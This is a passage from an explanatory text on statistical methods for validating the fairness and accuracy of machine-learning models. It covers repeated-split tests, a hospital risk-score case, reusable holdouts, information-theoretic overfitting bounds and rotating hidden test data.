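Taking the median also makes it harder to report a lucky split as an improvement. An analyst who ran ten independent tests at the 5% level and reported the best would find a false improvement 40% of the time. With the median rule, at least half of the splits in a run must give a low p-value. Auerbach and colleagues prove that, with enough splits per run, this rule is harder to manipulate in this way than a single split. If the p-values were independent, seven splits would be enough.

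They applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large US hospital used to choose patients for a programme of intensive care management. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled the top 3%. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. Because the programme was meant for the sickest patients, they measured accuracy as the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, and disparity as the difference between the Black and white averages. The candidates were random forests trained to predict the number of illnesses. The table gives averages over the seven splits.

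| Active chronic illnesses per enrolled patient | Hospital's algorithm | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| White patients | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Disparity | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The Black patients enrolled by the hospital's algorithm were sicker than the white patients, which suggests that they had to be sicker to qualify. The candidate algorithms selected sicker patients from both groups and nearly closed the gap. The median p-value was 0.0001. The measured reduction in disparity was about 82%, but the largest reduction the test could establish, without any loss of accuracy, was 64%, so 64% is the safer figure to cite in a dispute.

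A negative result is harder to interpret. There may be no better algorithm, there may be too little data to prove that one is better, or the search method may have failed to find one. A positive result doesn't certify any particular model, because each split produces a different candidate. Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the search method on all the data to get a replacement. That model is trained on more data than any candidate, but there is no untouched data left to test it on.

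### Reusing and rotating hidden data

A fresh evaluation set becomes validation data once the developer uses its result to improve the model. Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to delay this in *The reusable holdout*. A program called Thresholdout keeps the holdout data hidden and answers questions about each candidate's score:

1. It calculates the score on the training data and on the holdout data.
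2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training score.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, the program would usually report 81% for a model that scores 81% in training and 79% on the holdout. For a model that scores 92% in training and 80% on the holdout, it would report a number near 80%. The program thus reveals details of the holdout data mainly when a model has overfitted. It can answer a very large number of questions if few of them use any of the budget.

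In one simulation, Dwork and colleagues gave every case a random label, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set to choose among thousands of features got a classifier that scored above 60% on that same set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

This protection is hard to use for small subgroups. The noise has to hide any one person's influence, and each of the lender's 40 people changes the true positive rate by 2.5 points. Large networks also tend to look almost perfectly fair on their training data, which means many candidates would exceed the threshold and quickly use up the budget.

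Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) describe a more general way to keep account of reuse in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*. They limit how much information each step can reveal about the data, given everything revealed before, and add up the limits. For scores between 0 and 1, the average overfitting is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{total information}}{2n}}.$$

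The one-bit ladder reveals at most ln 2 = 0.69 units per answer, so 50 answers reveal at most 34.7. This makes the bound about 6 points with 5,000 cases and 66 points with 40. The bound still holds if the developer picks an earlier version of the model or stops early, as long as the total includes what was revealed by any extra look at the data used for that decision.

Zamani and colleagues also warn that restricting how much a model reveals about people's group membership, as some fairness methods do, doesn't stop it from overfitting other details of the data. A fairness gap measured on the sample is therefore not guaranteed to hold in the population.

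Rotation is simpler than either method. The developer divides the hidden data into batches, uses one for each major decision, and then moves that batch into the training or validation data. The developer can also score the previous model on the new batch to see whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder batch. The main drawback is that smaller batches give less precise scores. If 1,000 hidden prompts become five batches of 200, the standard error of a 90% refusal rate rises from 0.9 to 2.1 points. Rotation therefore works best when new data keep arriving, as with a lender that has new applicants every month or a team that can keep writing prompts.

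### Fewer minority cases for training

The main objection to these procedures is that holding back data for testing leaves less for training and selection, and the loss matters most for small subgroups. The experiments with separate constraint data support this objection. On COMPAS, training on half of the data lowered the training error from 21.6% to 15.4% but raised the test error by 2.5 percentage points, which suggests that the network fitted the smaller sample too closely.

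However, the loss from selecting on fewer people can be modest. Suppose 80 subgroup members who would repay are left after training, and the true positive rates of 100 candidate models vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The figures in the table are for independent, normally distributed errors.

| | Select on all 80 | Select on 40, test on 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's true advantage over the average model | 4.2 points | 3.2 points |
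| Average error in the reported score | 9 points too high | none |
| Standard error of the final test | no test | about 6 points |

Holding back half of the people lowers the chosen model's true positive rate by about one point, but it gives the developer a rough estimate that is not biased by the selection. This is probably worthwhile if someone will rely on the reported score, but not if the only aim is to choose the best available model.

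Developers can also reduce the amount of training data they lose to testing. Repeated cross-validation and the repeated splits of Auerbach and colleagues use each person for training in some rounds and testing in others. The PAC-Bayes bound needs no held-out data. A lender can also put a larger share of its majority applicants into training, since the precision of the fairness score hardly depends on them. But if a subgroup has only 40 people, these methods can't replace the 594 needed to verify a 5-point limit. The lender must get more data or accept that it can't verify that limit.

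### Wrong proxies and new populations

Larger samples, size-adaptive tests, corrected disparity estimators, confidence bounds, Seldonian safety tests, separate constraint data, PAC-Bayes bounds and reusable holdouts all address chance and overfitting within one population. They don't fix a score that measures the wrong thing, and they don't protect against a change of population unless the developer repeats them on data from the new one. Singh and colleagues make both points about audits. An audit's conclusions apply to the population the auditor sampled, and the outcomes it records may not match those that matter when people use the model.

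Rotating the validation set can help when the user population changes, if each new batch comes from the model's current users. When the metric is a poor proxy for fairness or safety, rotation can help only if the new batch tests something different, such as longer conversations instead of more prompts like the old ones.

The hospital's algorithm predicted patients' health costs as a proxy for their health needs. A 2019 study of the algorithm by Obermeyer and colleagues found that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A hidden test set of any size could have confirmed that the cost predictions were accurate without revealing that cost was the wrong target. When Auerbach and colleagues repeated their own test with later health costs as the measure of accuracy, they could no longer establish that a fairer and equally accurate algorithm existed.
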